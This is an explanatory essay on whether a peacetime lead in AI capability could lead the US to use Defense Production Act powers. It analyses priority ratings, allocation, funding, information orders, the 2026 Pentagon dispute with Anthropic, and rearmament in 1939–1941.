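# Whether a peacetime AI capability lead would trigger wartime production powers

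## The production powers and what would count as triggering them

Production powers are legal authorities that allow a government to direct private industry toward national defense. Officials can use them to make factories fill military orders first, decide who receives scarce materials, pay for new machinery, requisition goods or take over a plant. The main American statute is the *Defense Production Act of 1950* (DPA), which President Truman signed on September 8, 1950, in the third month of the Korean War.

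The act began with seven parts, called titles. Four of them, covering requisition, wages and prices, labor disputes and consumer credit, lapsed between April and June 1953, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2024). Of the other three, Title I lets the President set priorities and allocate supplies, Title III lets him pay firms to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers. Most of the act expires unless Congress extends it. As of August 2026, the expiry date was September 30, 2026, and a House committee had approved a bill to extend it by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

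Artificial intelligence raises the new question of whether the United States might use these old powers because one country has pulled ahead in AI, without a declared war or an attack. The answer depends a good deal on which power is involved and in what sense the lead would be the reason for using it.

### Five powers and one factory

Suppose a privately owned factory assembles 10,000 circuit boards a month, 7,000 for data-center servers and 3,000 for cars. The Army now wants 4,000 boards for missile guidance units, delivered on June 3.

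The Army's simplest tool is a priority rating, a mark on an order that obliges the supplier to fill it before unrated work. There are two grades, DO and DX. Every DO order outranks every unrated order, and every DX order outranks both. A short code for the program follows the grade. The Army's order would be marked DO-A2, since A2 stands for missile and space programs. That code appears in a list that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system for most industrial goods, revised in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

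*Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the factory 15 working days after the order arrives to accept or reject it in writing, or ten for a DX order. The factory cannot refuse because its order book is full. If it can deliver the missile boards and everything else on time, it keeps its schedule. If it cannot, the server and car companies wait, even if their boards are finished and ready to ship. If a DX order then arrives for July 15, the factory again tries to meet both dates first, and delays the DO order only if it cannot. The owner may still refuse a buyer who will not accept the usual terms of sale, or an order for something the factory does not make.

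To fill a DO-A2 order, the factory must place its own DO-A2 order for chips, so the chip supplier has to move the factory up its queue too. The same requirement applies to each supplier further down the chain.

Factories are paid for rated orders at the price they would charge for comparable unrated ones. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) reports that in April 2020 the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The more serious limit is physical capacity, because a rating changes which orders a factory fills first but doesn't help a factory that makes 10,000 boards a month make any more. Ratings don't normally cover machines for expanding the plant unless the government gives specific permission.

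Allocation goes further, because the government can act without placing any order at all. It is a decision on who may receive or use a scarce material, service or facility. The current rules, which the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* reproduces (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), provide for three forms:

- A set-aside would make the factory hold capacity open, say for 2,000 boards in July, in anticipation of rated orders that have not yet come.
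- A directive would tell it to do something or stop doing it, for example to stop making boards for cars.
- An allotment would fix the most that may go to a given defense use, such as so many tons of copper laminate for missile boards.

The Commerce Department may issue such orders only when ratings cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on ratings would badly disrupt normal supply. It must also spread the burden fairly, so it could not shut down this factory's civilian business and leave a competitor's untouched.

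Title III lets the government offer production incentives, which a factory owner is free to refuse. The government can guarantee a bank loan to the factory, lend to it directly, or promise to buy its boards for up to ten years. It can also install government-owned machines in the factory and later sell them to the owner. Of the five powers, production incentives are the one meant to add capacity. They are also likely to be slow, since somebody has to build the new line, staff it, and get its boards approved before the Army benefits.

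Requisition means the government takes goods, such as finished boards or a stock of chips, and leaves the owner with a claim for payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*, Title II of the original act allowed the government to requisition materials, property and facilities. That title ended on June 30, 1953, and the DPA now has nothing in its place. Officials who want boards already in stock have to buy them, with a rated order if the owner would rather sell to someone else.

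The surviving authority to seize a plant lies outside the DPA. Under *Utilization of industry*, a U.S. Code provision dating from 1948, the President can order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If the factory refuses the order, fails to give it the required precedence or does not deliver, the President may take immediate possession and have a government agency run it. The government must pay the owner a fair rent, and labor and safety laws continue to apply. This power does not require a war, but for an order above $25 million the President must notify the armed services committees of Congress and wait through 60 days of session, during which either chamber can vote against the order. A separate seizure power in the U.S. Code, covering arms, ammunition and necessary military supplies, applies only in war or when war is imminent. Both powers require a refusal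 first, so they serve mostly as a threat to companies that might not fill their rated orders.

### Three levels of use

It is more useful to sort uses of these powers by how much of the economy they affect, since knowing which power the government used does not tell us that. A loan to one factory and nationwide copper rationing are both production controls in a loose sense, but only the rationing resembles the wartime controls of 1942.

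| Level | What the government does | Effect on the circuit-board factory | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Production incentives for single bottlenecks | Pays for more capacity in one scarce item | An offer of money, which the owner may decline | Taxpayers bear the cost |
| 2. Priority ratings for named programs | Puts orders for those programs first | Missile boards go ahead of server and car boards | Some customers wait longer |
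| 3. Economy-wide control | Divides basic materials between military and civilian industry and limits civilian output | Copper and chips arrive only for approved uses, and car boards may stop | Whole classes of consumer goods become scarce |

An allocation order for a single product is level 2, and so is seizing one plant after its owner refuses an order. Both are harsher than a rating, but they serve a particular need and leave most of the economy alone. Level 3 starts when officials divide up materials that nearly every industry uses. The War Production Board, the agency in charge of American industry during the Second World War, did this from 1942.

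The powers now in force do not cover all of level 3. The 1950 act let the President ration consumer goods and fix wages and prices, but those powers lapsed in 1953. Wage or price controls would now require a joint resolution of Congress, and rationing gasoline among consumers would also need congressional approval. Commerce's own rules bar it from using allocation to ration goods at the retail level. A President could still allocate a scarce industrial material, but many of the controls that kept prices down while factories switched to war work would require new legislation.

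Compelling a firm can be administratively easier than paying it, so a more drastic measure does not always require more paperwork. The President generally has to personally make a written determination before the government commits to buying boards under Title III, but the Department of Defense can put a DO rating on an order for an established program without involving the White House.

For the same reason, readers learn little from a headline such as "President invokes wartime powers." Levin recounts that after the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, for housing construction and for restoring electrical systems. The Biden administration used the same title of the act in 2022 during a shortage of infant formula. Neither would normally be called mobilization. The act provides for ordinary use, since section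 107 directs the President to secure supplies for defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency." A prediction that competition in AI will trigger wartime powers therefore means little unless the person making it specifies a level, because at level 1 a single loan to a maker of electrical transformers could make it true.

Peacetime here means that there is no declared war and that no major rival has attacked the United States, though a limited war abroad may be under way. The definition is loose because a stricter one would exclude the Korean War, during which Congress passed the act.

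### What counts as a trigger

A lead in AI triggers a production power when the government would not have used the power without the lead. Officials' public statements are only part of the evidence for this causal link.

Suppose the Army had planned for two years to buy the 4,000 missile boards to replace old stock, and its announcement adds a line about winning the AI race. This order merely mentions AI, because the Army would have placed it anyway. Now suppose the Army had no plan to buy more air-defense missiles, but intelligence officers report that a rival's AI systems are a year ahead and already planning air attacks better than human staffs can. If the Army then orders more missiles within months and rates the orders, that counts as a trigger, even if the announcement never mentions AI.

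Many real cases would fall between the two. The Army might buy 12,000 boards after the intelligence report when it would have bought 4,000 anyway. The lead would then account for the additional 8,000 and for any rise in priority rating from DO to DX. Useful evidence would include earlier budgets, the timing of the decision relative to the news, and whether officials treated suppliers unconnected to AI the same way.

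An AI lead is easy to confuse with an AI boom. If data centers buy so many transformers that electric utilities cannot get any, the government might rate the utilities' orders or pay for a new transformer plant. AI would have caused the shortage, but it would be just as bad if every country's systems were equally good. Such a case passes the test only if officials acted to keep or close a lead. AI and production policy are most likely to meet over chips, transformers and power plants, where ordinary scarcity could explain much of what the government does.

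### What a lead in AI is, and what it cannot do

An AI capability lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, whether or not its armed forces use them. If an American company has a system in January that no Chinese developer can match until September, the lead is eight months. Analysts could reasonably disagree about the length of a lead, or even about who has it, because one country may be ahead at writing software and behind at controlling drones, and a developer may keep its best system private.

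The motive for using production powers depends on who is ahead. If a rival leads, the motive is direct, because officials fear what the rival will do with its lead and want defenses before that happens. If the United States leads, the motive is less direct, and it is harder to convince the country that it faces an emergency. Washington might still want to turn its advantage into equipment before the advantage disappears, or to protect the chips and electricity that the lead depends on. It might also expect a rival that is falling behind to do something rash.

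A lead in software does not by itself produce weapons. If a new AI system designs a better missile guidance board, the circuit-board factory can receive the design the same day, but it will still make 10,000 boards a month and wait just as long for chips. The Army still has to test the design, decide to buy it, find a company that can build the missile around it and train soldiers to use the missile. AI may shorten several of these steps, but someone has to carry them out, and the production powers act mainly on factory production.

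Some uses of AI skip most of that chain. A better system could break into computer networks, sift intelligence or plan operations with equipment a country already owns. A rival's lead might therefore be dangerous before the rival builds any new weapons, and a rated order for missile circuit boards may then be a poor response. The government might do better to secure computing capacity or repair vulnerable software.

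Using production powers in response to a lead requires threat perception, a legal finding and political consent. Officials must first see the lead as a threat that more production would help to meet. The President or a delegate must then state in writing that the facts satisfy the conditions in the statute. Political consent must come from Congress, which votes the money and renews the law, from companies, which can fill an order promptly or fight it in court, and from the public, which has to put up with any shortages that follow. How much of each the government needs varies with the level. A loan to the circuit-board factory might go almost unnoticed outside the defense committees. If the government ordered that factory and every one like it to stop making boards for cars, car buyers would have to believe in the threat.

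## What the law requires, and whether it reaches AI companies

A President who wanted to use production powers in response to a lead in AI would face few initial legal obstacles. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, he can use each of its main powers without a war or a declared national emergency. He or an official acting for him must judge that the action serves national defense, and for some powers must put the reasons in writing. The law is less clear about what the government may demand from a company that sells access to an AI model, because Congress wrote the act with factories in mind.

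### Ratings and allocations

Section 101(a) of the act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, grants both compulsory powers. The President may give priority to any order that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," and may require any company he finds capable of the work to accept it. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for the same purpose.

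The word "deems" makes the President's own judgment the test. He might conclude that a rival's lead in AI has made its missiles more accurate, and that the Army needs more interceptors. He would not have to prove that the lead exists, or that interceptors are the best response, before the Army gave its order for guidance boards a priority rating.

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, adds a requirement for using section 101. As Levin told Congress, a cabinet secretary must first determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides for military production, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most other programs. The order also divides the power to issue ratings and allocations by type of goods. Commerce has this power over everything the order does not assign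 to another department, which would presumably include chips, data centers and AI software.

Section 101(b) sets a stricter test for one use of section 101. The government may not "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the President makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

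The statute requires these findings only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 summary describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The reason for the limit, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, is that Congress in 1953 kept the power for defense production but mostly ended its use in the civilian market, with an exception for special cases of shortage. The Army can therefore rate its order for 4,000 missile boards without any finding of scarcity. If the government divided the country's whole output of circuit boards among carmakers, hospitals and phone companies, the President would have to make both findings.

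The findings that section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act requires can be short. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found in a single sentence that medical resources needed against the coronavirus, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the criteria. He also authorized the health secretary to add items later. He had declared a national emergency five days earlier, but section 101(b) did not require one.

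For energy, section 101(c) lets the President issue orders prioritizing or allocating equipment and services to "maximize domestic energy supplies." He must find that the items are scarce, critical and essential to energy work, and that the work cannot reasonably proceed without the order. A shortage of gas turbines or transformers at power plants could meet that test, whether the electricity was going to data centers or to homes. A 1975 law keeps section 101(c) in force even if Congress lets the rest of the act expire, so it may outlast the other compulsory powers that bear on AI.

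### What counts as national defense

Nearly every power in the act depends on the meaning of "national defense." Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the term covers "programs for military and energy production or construction," military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity." It also includes emergency preparedness under the main disaster-relief law and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration."

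This definition does not require an enemy, an attack or a state of war. Section 107 mentions peacetime, and section 101(d) requires agencies to write rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions." A company that called the DPA a wartime law would be partly right about its history, but the text contradicts that description.

Still, the definition covers programs, and a lead in AI is not a program, so officials have to connect the lead to something they want made or done. That is easy if the Army orders missiles, and probably easy if it orders an AI system to help air-defense crews choose targets.

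The legal case is harder to make if the government wants a private company to train a bigger general-purpose model so that the United States stays ahead of China. Officials could describe the company's data center as critical infrastructure, which the act defines to include cyber-based systems whose loss would seriously damage national security, including economic security. But the act covers the "protection and restoration" of critical infrastructure. That phrase suggests guarding and repairing what already exists, and reading it to cover a larger training run is a stretch. Officials could also point to a nearby power plant, since the act covers energy production, but that would support an order for turbines better than an order for the model. The government would have a stronger case if the model had a military user and a program to put it into service.

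### Money, information and voluntary agreements

Suppose the government wants to spend $80 million in production incentives on a new line for missile boards. Under section 303, which is in the U.S. Code, the President must personally determine three things in writing, with supporting explanation:

- The boards are essential to national defense.
- Industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide the capability in time without the government's help.
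- Paying for it under section 303 is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

He must also notify the House and Senate committees that oversee the act before acting on the shortfall. If total spending on one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government must wait 30 days after notifying the committees in writing. For an industrial resource, which would include the boards, Congress must also pass an act allowing the larger amount. Congress has sometimes done this for a single product, as when it raised the limit for radiation-hardened electronics (chips built to survive in space or near a nuclear explosion) to $106 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003.

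Section 303 also comes closer than any other part of the DPA to describing a response to a technological lead. One of its purposes is the "rapid transition of emerging technologies" from commercial research to defense use. That purpose would fit well if an American company had the world's best AI model and the armed forces were slow to adopt it.

The second determination would be harder to make for AI than for missile boards. If companies are already building data centers as fast as they can get electricity, the President can't easily say that industry will fail to provide them without federal money. He would have a better case for a component with few civilian buyers, such as a specialized chip that lets a missile run an AI system without a radio link.

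The President can also waive the requirements during a national emergency declared by Congress or the President. The wording doesn't require the emergency to be related to the shortfall, although the March 2020 order that waived these requirements for medical supplies did tie the waiver to the coronavirus emergency. Without an emergency, he can waive them if he determines, again personally, that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would "severely impair national defense capability." A President alarmed by a rival's AI systems could use this second waiver to exceed $50 million, though he would still need money that Congress had appropriated.

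Executive Order 13603 lets agency heads make the determinations for loans and loan guarantees, so the President does not have to sign each one.

Before spending anything, officials may want to know how large the lead is. Section 705 of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He can require reports, inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony if he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether industry can support national defense. Someone with authority must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure no other agency can supply adequate data. The power to collect information continues for two years after the act lapses.

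Section 708 lets the President bring competitors together in voluntary agreements to help provide for national defense, after finding that conditions exist which, in the words of the U.S. Code, "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." The companies then get a legal defense if their actions under the agreement would otherwise break antitrust or contract law. Three AI developers might use such an agreement to share warnings about foreign attempts to steal their models, or to lend each other computing capacity for a defense project. A rival's lead could probably support the finding, since the law requires only that conditions "may" pose a threat. However, the government cannot use section 708 to make an unwilling developer join.

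### Powers that need a war or an emergency

Some other powers do depend on war or emergency, most clearly the power to seize arms plants when war is under way or imminent. An eight-month lead in AI would not make war imminent by itself. Officials would need evidence that the rival was preparing to attack, or that fighting was about to start for some other reason, and the case for seizure would then rest mainly on that evidence rather than on the lead. A peacetime President who wanted to threaten to seize a plant would turn first to the 1948 seizure power.

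The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President take control of wire communications facilities if he proclaims that a state or threat of war exists. That power might matter if a rival's AI systems were breaking into American networks, but it does not extend to manufacturing goods such as missile boards.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, lets the President block or regulate transactions that involve foreign countries or their nationals after he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to stop an American company from doing business with a Chinese AI developer, but not to make a factory in Ohio take an Army contract ahead of its other work. The law may therefore be more useful than the Defense Production Act for slowing a rival down, but it is mostly unsuited to increasing American production.

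Emergency declarations would also not revive the wage, price, requisition and labor powers that lapsed in 1953. In 2009, Congress formally repealed the titles that had granted them, according to the U.S. Code (2023).

### Acting without a statute

If the DPA did not go far enough, whether a President could act on his own authority would depend mainly on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. During the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steel strike would cut off supplies for the troops, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not rely on any statute, arguing instead that the Constitution gave him the power as President and commander in chief.

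The Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Congress had authorized some seizures, including in Title II of the DPA, but the government's lawyers considered that procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting the President seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

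Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. In his view, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.

On this approach, a rated order for missile boards is legally strong because section 101 authorizes it, while an order to hand over a warehouse of AI chips would be weak if no statute authorized it. Congress once enacted a requisition title, let it expire and then repealed it, and a court could easily read that as a decision against the power. *Youngstown* is particularly relevant to an AI lead because Truman lost even though the country was at war and he could argue that soldiers needed steel. A President who acted because a rival might gain a military advantage next year would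 have a less immediate danger to cite.

The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs adds a second limit, which applies even when the President has a statute to rely on. The Court struck down the core of the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written soon afterward, connects the ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers from unclear wording. For production powers, this means that if section 101 doesn't cover a demand, declaring an emergency over AI won't change that.

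The ruling probably has little effect on ordinary ratings. Congress clearly intended the DPA to let the government direct private companies, and section 101 specifically describes putting defense orders first. The government's legal risk grows as its demands become less familiar. A court might accept an order for the first 5,000 chips off a production line but reject one that in effect put the government in charge of how a company develops AI.

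### A bill that would require an emergency

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would restrict peacetime use of Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the main disaster-relief law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary.

This would be a big change for ordinary defense buying. The Army's order for missile boards can carry a rating today because it belongs to an approved program, but it would then need a connection to one of the three kinds of emergency. A response to an AI lead would also need such a connection, and neither the disaster nor the health category seems to fit.

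The President could still declare a national emergency over AI. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and Congress generally needs a veto-proof majority to end one that the President wants to keep. The bill would therefore create a fairly low legal barrier, but its political effect could be larger. The Defense Department can now rate an order with little publicity, whereas under the bill the President would have to sign a declaration that the country faced an emergency.

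The bill would, however, loosen the rules on spending. It would let an official on an interagency committee make the section 303 determinations that only the President can make now. It would also raise the threshold for notifying Congress from $50 million to $100 million and remove the need for an act of Congress above it. The bill would therefore make level 2 harder to reach in peacetime and level 1 easier, so a government worried about AI would have more reason to start by paying for capacity.

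The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, to report the bill. As of August 13, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

### The 2023 reporting order

The government had used the DPA on AI companies before any of these proposals. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required certain AI developers to report on their training activities, the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system do harmful things, and their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The order relied on the power to collect information under Title VII. It did not require any company to build a model, sell one or give government orders priority.

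Republicans attacked even this as overreach. Their objection has some basis in the text, because section 705 exists to help the government administer the DPA and study the industrial base. A continuing duty to report safety tests can look more like regulation of AI than a study of what industry could produce for defense. The government would reply that it cannot judge an industry's capability without knowing what its products do, and that only the developers have the test results. That reply seems reasonable for tests of whether a model can break into computer networks or help design weapons, but less convincing for tests of whether a chatbot is rude.

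President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 without needing Congress to act. The rescission did not change section 705, so a later President could issue a similar demand. An information order is a likely first step if officials begin to fear that a rival has pulled ahead. To measure the rival's lead, they would need to know how good the best American systems are, including unreleased ones.

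### The threat against Anthropic

A dispute in February 2026 raised the prospect of much stronger action. Anthropic, an American AI company, had a contract to supply its model Claude to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had originally accepted the company's usage policy as part of the contract, and that policy ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum directing the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

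On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to use the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein concluded from the reporting that Hegseth probably meant Title I. Using Title I would have gone much further than the 2023 order, because the government would have been compelling a company to supply its product.

Rozenshtein describes it as well established that the government can claim priority for a service that a company already sells, and agencies have regularly used priority ratings to buy software and information technology services. The Pentagon, however, wanted different terms for Claude rather than priority access, so lawyers could disagree about whether it was asking for the same product or a new one.

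The government could argue that a version of Claude without the usage policy would be the same product, because it would have the same weights and abilities and only the contract would change. It could try to obtain that version with a rated order, but Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of the usual terms of sale that a buyer must accept. The Commerce Department would then probably have to use its power to direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway. Alternatively, the government could rely on Section 101(a), which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate, and treat the removal of the restrictions as such a condition.

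Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service. It sold Claude to no one without them, so the Pentagon was demanding something the company did not make. On this view, section 101 lets the government go ahead of other customers for what a company already sells, but doesn't let it make the company change what it sells.

The disagreement leads to an older question about whether the DPA lets the government force a company to make something it does not normally make. Rozenshtein draws on the work of James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who has written about this question at length. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the DPA does allow this. Baker doubts it, because he thinks Congress would have clearly said so if it had meant to grant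 that power.

The regulations do not settle whether the government can order a company to make something it does not already make. They let a company refuse such orders, which helps Anthropic. But they also let Commerce override the refusal, which suggests that the department thinks it has the power to compel production. A regulation can't, however, give Commerce more authority than Congress did. The 2020 ventilator order to General Motors is a weak precedent for the government. Although GM is a carmaker, it was already preparing to build ventilators with another company, and it did not challenge the order in court.

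Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government. That seems right if the government demanded only a change to the contract. The argument would be less persuasive if Anthropic enforced its usage policy partly through technical controls that its engineers had to rebuild, because the government would then be demanding new work as well as new terms.

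A demand to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Anthropic trains some limits into the model itself, so removing them would mean changing the weights. The government's one good textual argument would rest on the act's definition of services, which includes effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. The President can designate any technology as critical if he considers it essential to national defense, so he could designate AI and then call retraining a service. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant these definitions to let officials determine what a company's AI model will and will not do.

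Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The comparison helps Anthropic only up to a point, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that fills gaps in court procedure, while the DPA expressly lets the government compel production. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question more directly than the FBI's request did. An order to reverse a company's choices about how to train a model might violate the First Amendment if those choices are editorial. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices about what an algorithm shows users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection should extend.

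The threat put some pressure on Anthropic regardless of how a court might have ruled. Refusing an order would have risked criminal penalties, and the government could have asked a federal court to enforce the order by injunction. Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expected Anthropic to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order within days. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

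Hegseth had called Anthropic a risk to the defense supply chain while threatening to use a law meant for goods that national defense needs. A supplier can be both important and unreliable, but a judge would probably have asked the government to reconcile the two claims.

The Pentagon let the Friday deadline pass without issuing a DPA order. Instead, on February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court in March, but the challenge did not require a judge to decide whether section 101 covers a changed model.

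The threat does not meet the earlier test for a production power triggered by an AI lead, because the dispute was about who sets the limits on military use of AI. It could have happened just as easily if American and Chinese models had been equally good. The threat does show that a Defense Secretary was willing to threaten an AI company with the DPA in peacetime, over a contract dispute.

### Chips, data centers and models

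Suppose the Air Force wants to run a new AI system for planning air defense and asks for 5,000 AI chips, a month's use of 20,000 chips in a commercial data center, and access to the best available model. Section 101 applies to all three requests, but more strongly to some than to others.

| What the government wants | Closest term in the act | Putting a defense order first | Dividing the supply among civilian users |
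|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Materials | Clearly allowed | Needs the section 101(b) findings |
| Data center capacity | Facilities and services | Allowed for capacity already on sale | The findings may not be needed |
| Model access | Services | Allowed for the service as sold, doubtful for a changed model | Hardly useful unless computing capacity is short |

Chips are legally the simplest case because they are manufactured products, like the circuit boards, and the act's definition of materials includes components and products of every kind. The difficulty is that factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, often for American companies that design them. A rated order can make the American designer supply the Air Force before its other customers when the chips arrive, but it cannot compel the Taiwanese factory to make them sooner.

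Much data center capacity is inside the United States, so the government can reach it more directly. The act's definition of facilities covers nearly all types of buildings and the services connected with their use. If a data center is full, the cloud company would have to delay or move other customers to make room for the Air Force. A drug company halfway through a month of simulations might lose its place. The effect would be quick because the servers are already running.

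Section 101(a) lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress added "services" in 1991, but section 101(b), which requires two findings, still mentions only "material." Read literally, section 101(b) would require findings before the government rationed chips among civilian buyers, but not before it rationed time on the same chips in a data center. A court might not accept such an odd result. The definition of materials also includes services ancillary to the use of a product, and a lawyer could argue that renting out chips by the hour is such a service. A careful administration would make the findings anyway, because doing so takes little effort and would give its opponents one fewer argument.

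An AI company with enough computing capacity can serve the same model to the Air Force and to millions of other customers, whereas a factory that sends a missile board to the Army cannot send the same board to a car company. Priority over other customers therefore helps the government only when computing capacity is short. At other times the government can usually buy the service like any other customer, and is likely to use the DPA only when the company attaches conditions that officials won't accept or withholds its best model. An order to provide an unreleased model would raise the same difficulty as the demand on Anthropic, since the company could truthfully say that it did not yet sell what the government wanted.

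## American rearmament before Pearl Harbor, 1939 to 1941

The United States gained most of its Second World War production powers before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. In the year after June 1940, Congress let President Roosevelt put military orders first, compel factories to accept them, seize plants and divide up scarce materials. The period is therefore a good test of whether a threat abroad can lead a government to use such powers without an attack. It also shows how far a government will go with them in peacetime, because Roosevelt's officials did little to restrict civilian industry until the last months of 1941.

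### How the powers accumulated

A 1920 law made the assistant secretary of war responsible for planning industrial mobilization, according to the U.S. Army. The Army and Navy later wrote an Industrial Mobilization Plan. The planners assumed that the country would already be at war and that Congress would grant almost any power the President requested. They wanted a single administrator to run the whole war economy.

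In August 1939 Roosevelt set up the War Resources Board, a group of businessmen under Edward Stettinius of United States Steel, to survey the country's resources and suggest how to mobilize them. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's *The Paradox of Planning* (1996), the board told him that the country did not need to expand its steel or aluminum capacity. It also recommended that one all-powerful agency take charge if war came. Liberals, farmers and labor unions objected that nobody on the board represented them. Roosevelt disliked the advice, and he dissolved the board in November and withheld its report from the public.

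After Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt proclaimed a limited national emergency in September 1939, but he did not ask Congress for new powers over industry, partly because he feared that a partisan debate would end in a law restricting him. Even his requests for money met resistance. In April 1940 the House Appropriations Committee recommended 57 new airplanes instead of the 496 he requested and cut an air base in Alaska. *Preparing for Defense*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the mobilization, dates the committee's report to April 3.

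Six days later Germany invaded Denmark and Norway. By the end of June it had also conquered the Netherlands and Belgium, defeated France and driven the British army off the continent. Congress became far more generous. In less than a month it approved the roughly $1.2 billion in spending and contract authority that Roosevelt had requested on May 16, and it added about $1.75 billion before the end of June.

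Powers over industry came more slowly than the money. On May 28 Roosevelt appointed seven advisers on subjects such as industrial production, labor and prices. He did not need a new law because he used one from the First World War, which the War Production Board's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946) describes as a "long dormant statute". The advisers had little power to compel anyone, however.

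The government gained its first real power to compel industry on June 28, 1940, when a new statute let the President give Army and Navy contracts priority over private and export orders. Four days later, U.S. Congress' *An Act To expedite the strengthening of the national defense* (1940) authorized the War Department to build plants to make military supplies. In September, the law that introduced the first peacetime draft also let the government place obligatory orders with industry and, if necessary, seize plants and run them, much as the 1948 seizure law does today.

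The draft helped make this clause possible. Several members of Congress argued that a government that could conscript young men should also be able to conscript factories, especially while companies were holding out for better contract terms. Senator Robert Taft opposed conscripting either men or factories, saying "I do not propose to vote for any measure to draft property." Roosevelt signed the bill on September 16, seven weeks before a presidential election.

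In January 1941 Roosevelt gave the priority power to a new agency, the Office of Production Management. Two months later Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let him supply weapons and other goods to any country whose defense he considered vital to that of the United States. The priority law covered only Army and Navy orders, so it did not suit this program.

On May 27 Roosevelt declared an unlimited national emergency, and on May 31 a new statute broadened his priority power. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a later chapter of the official history, explains that he could now give priority to orders for friendly governments and to other defense-related work, such as housing near weapons plants. A rating could also extend to subcontractors supplying a rated order. Most importantly, the President could allocate scarce materials, which settled any doubt about whether officials could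 direct aluminum to cooking pots instead of juke boxes. This power covered whatever was "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, wording that closely resembles section 101 of the present Defense Production Act.

In June Roosevelt used his powers to take over a plant for the first time, sending the Army into a North American Aviation factory to keep a labor dispute from disrupting aircraft production. The seizure was severe for the people involved, but it affected one factory and left the rest of the aircraft industry in private hands, so it belongs at level 2 on the scale used earlier.

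By the summer of 1941, Roosevelt had legal authority for everything at levels 1 and 2 and much of level 3, but he still could not control prices. The Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, which he had created in April, issued price orders it had no power to enforce, and he did not ask Congress for price-control legislation until July 30.

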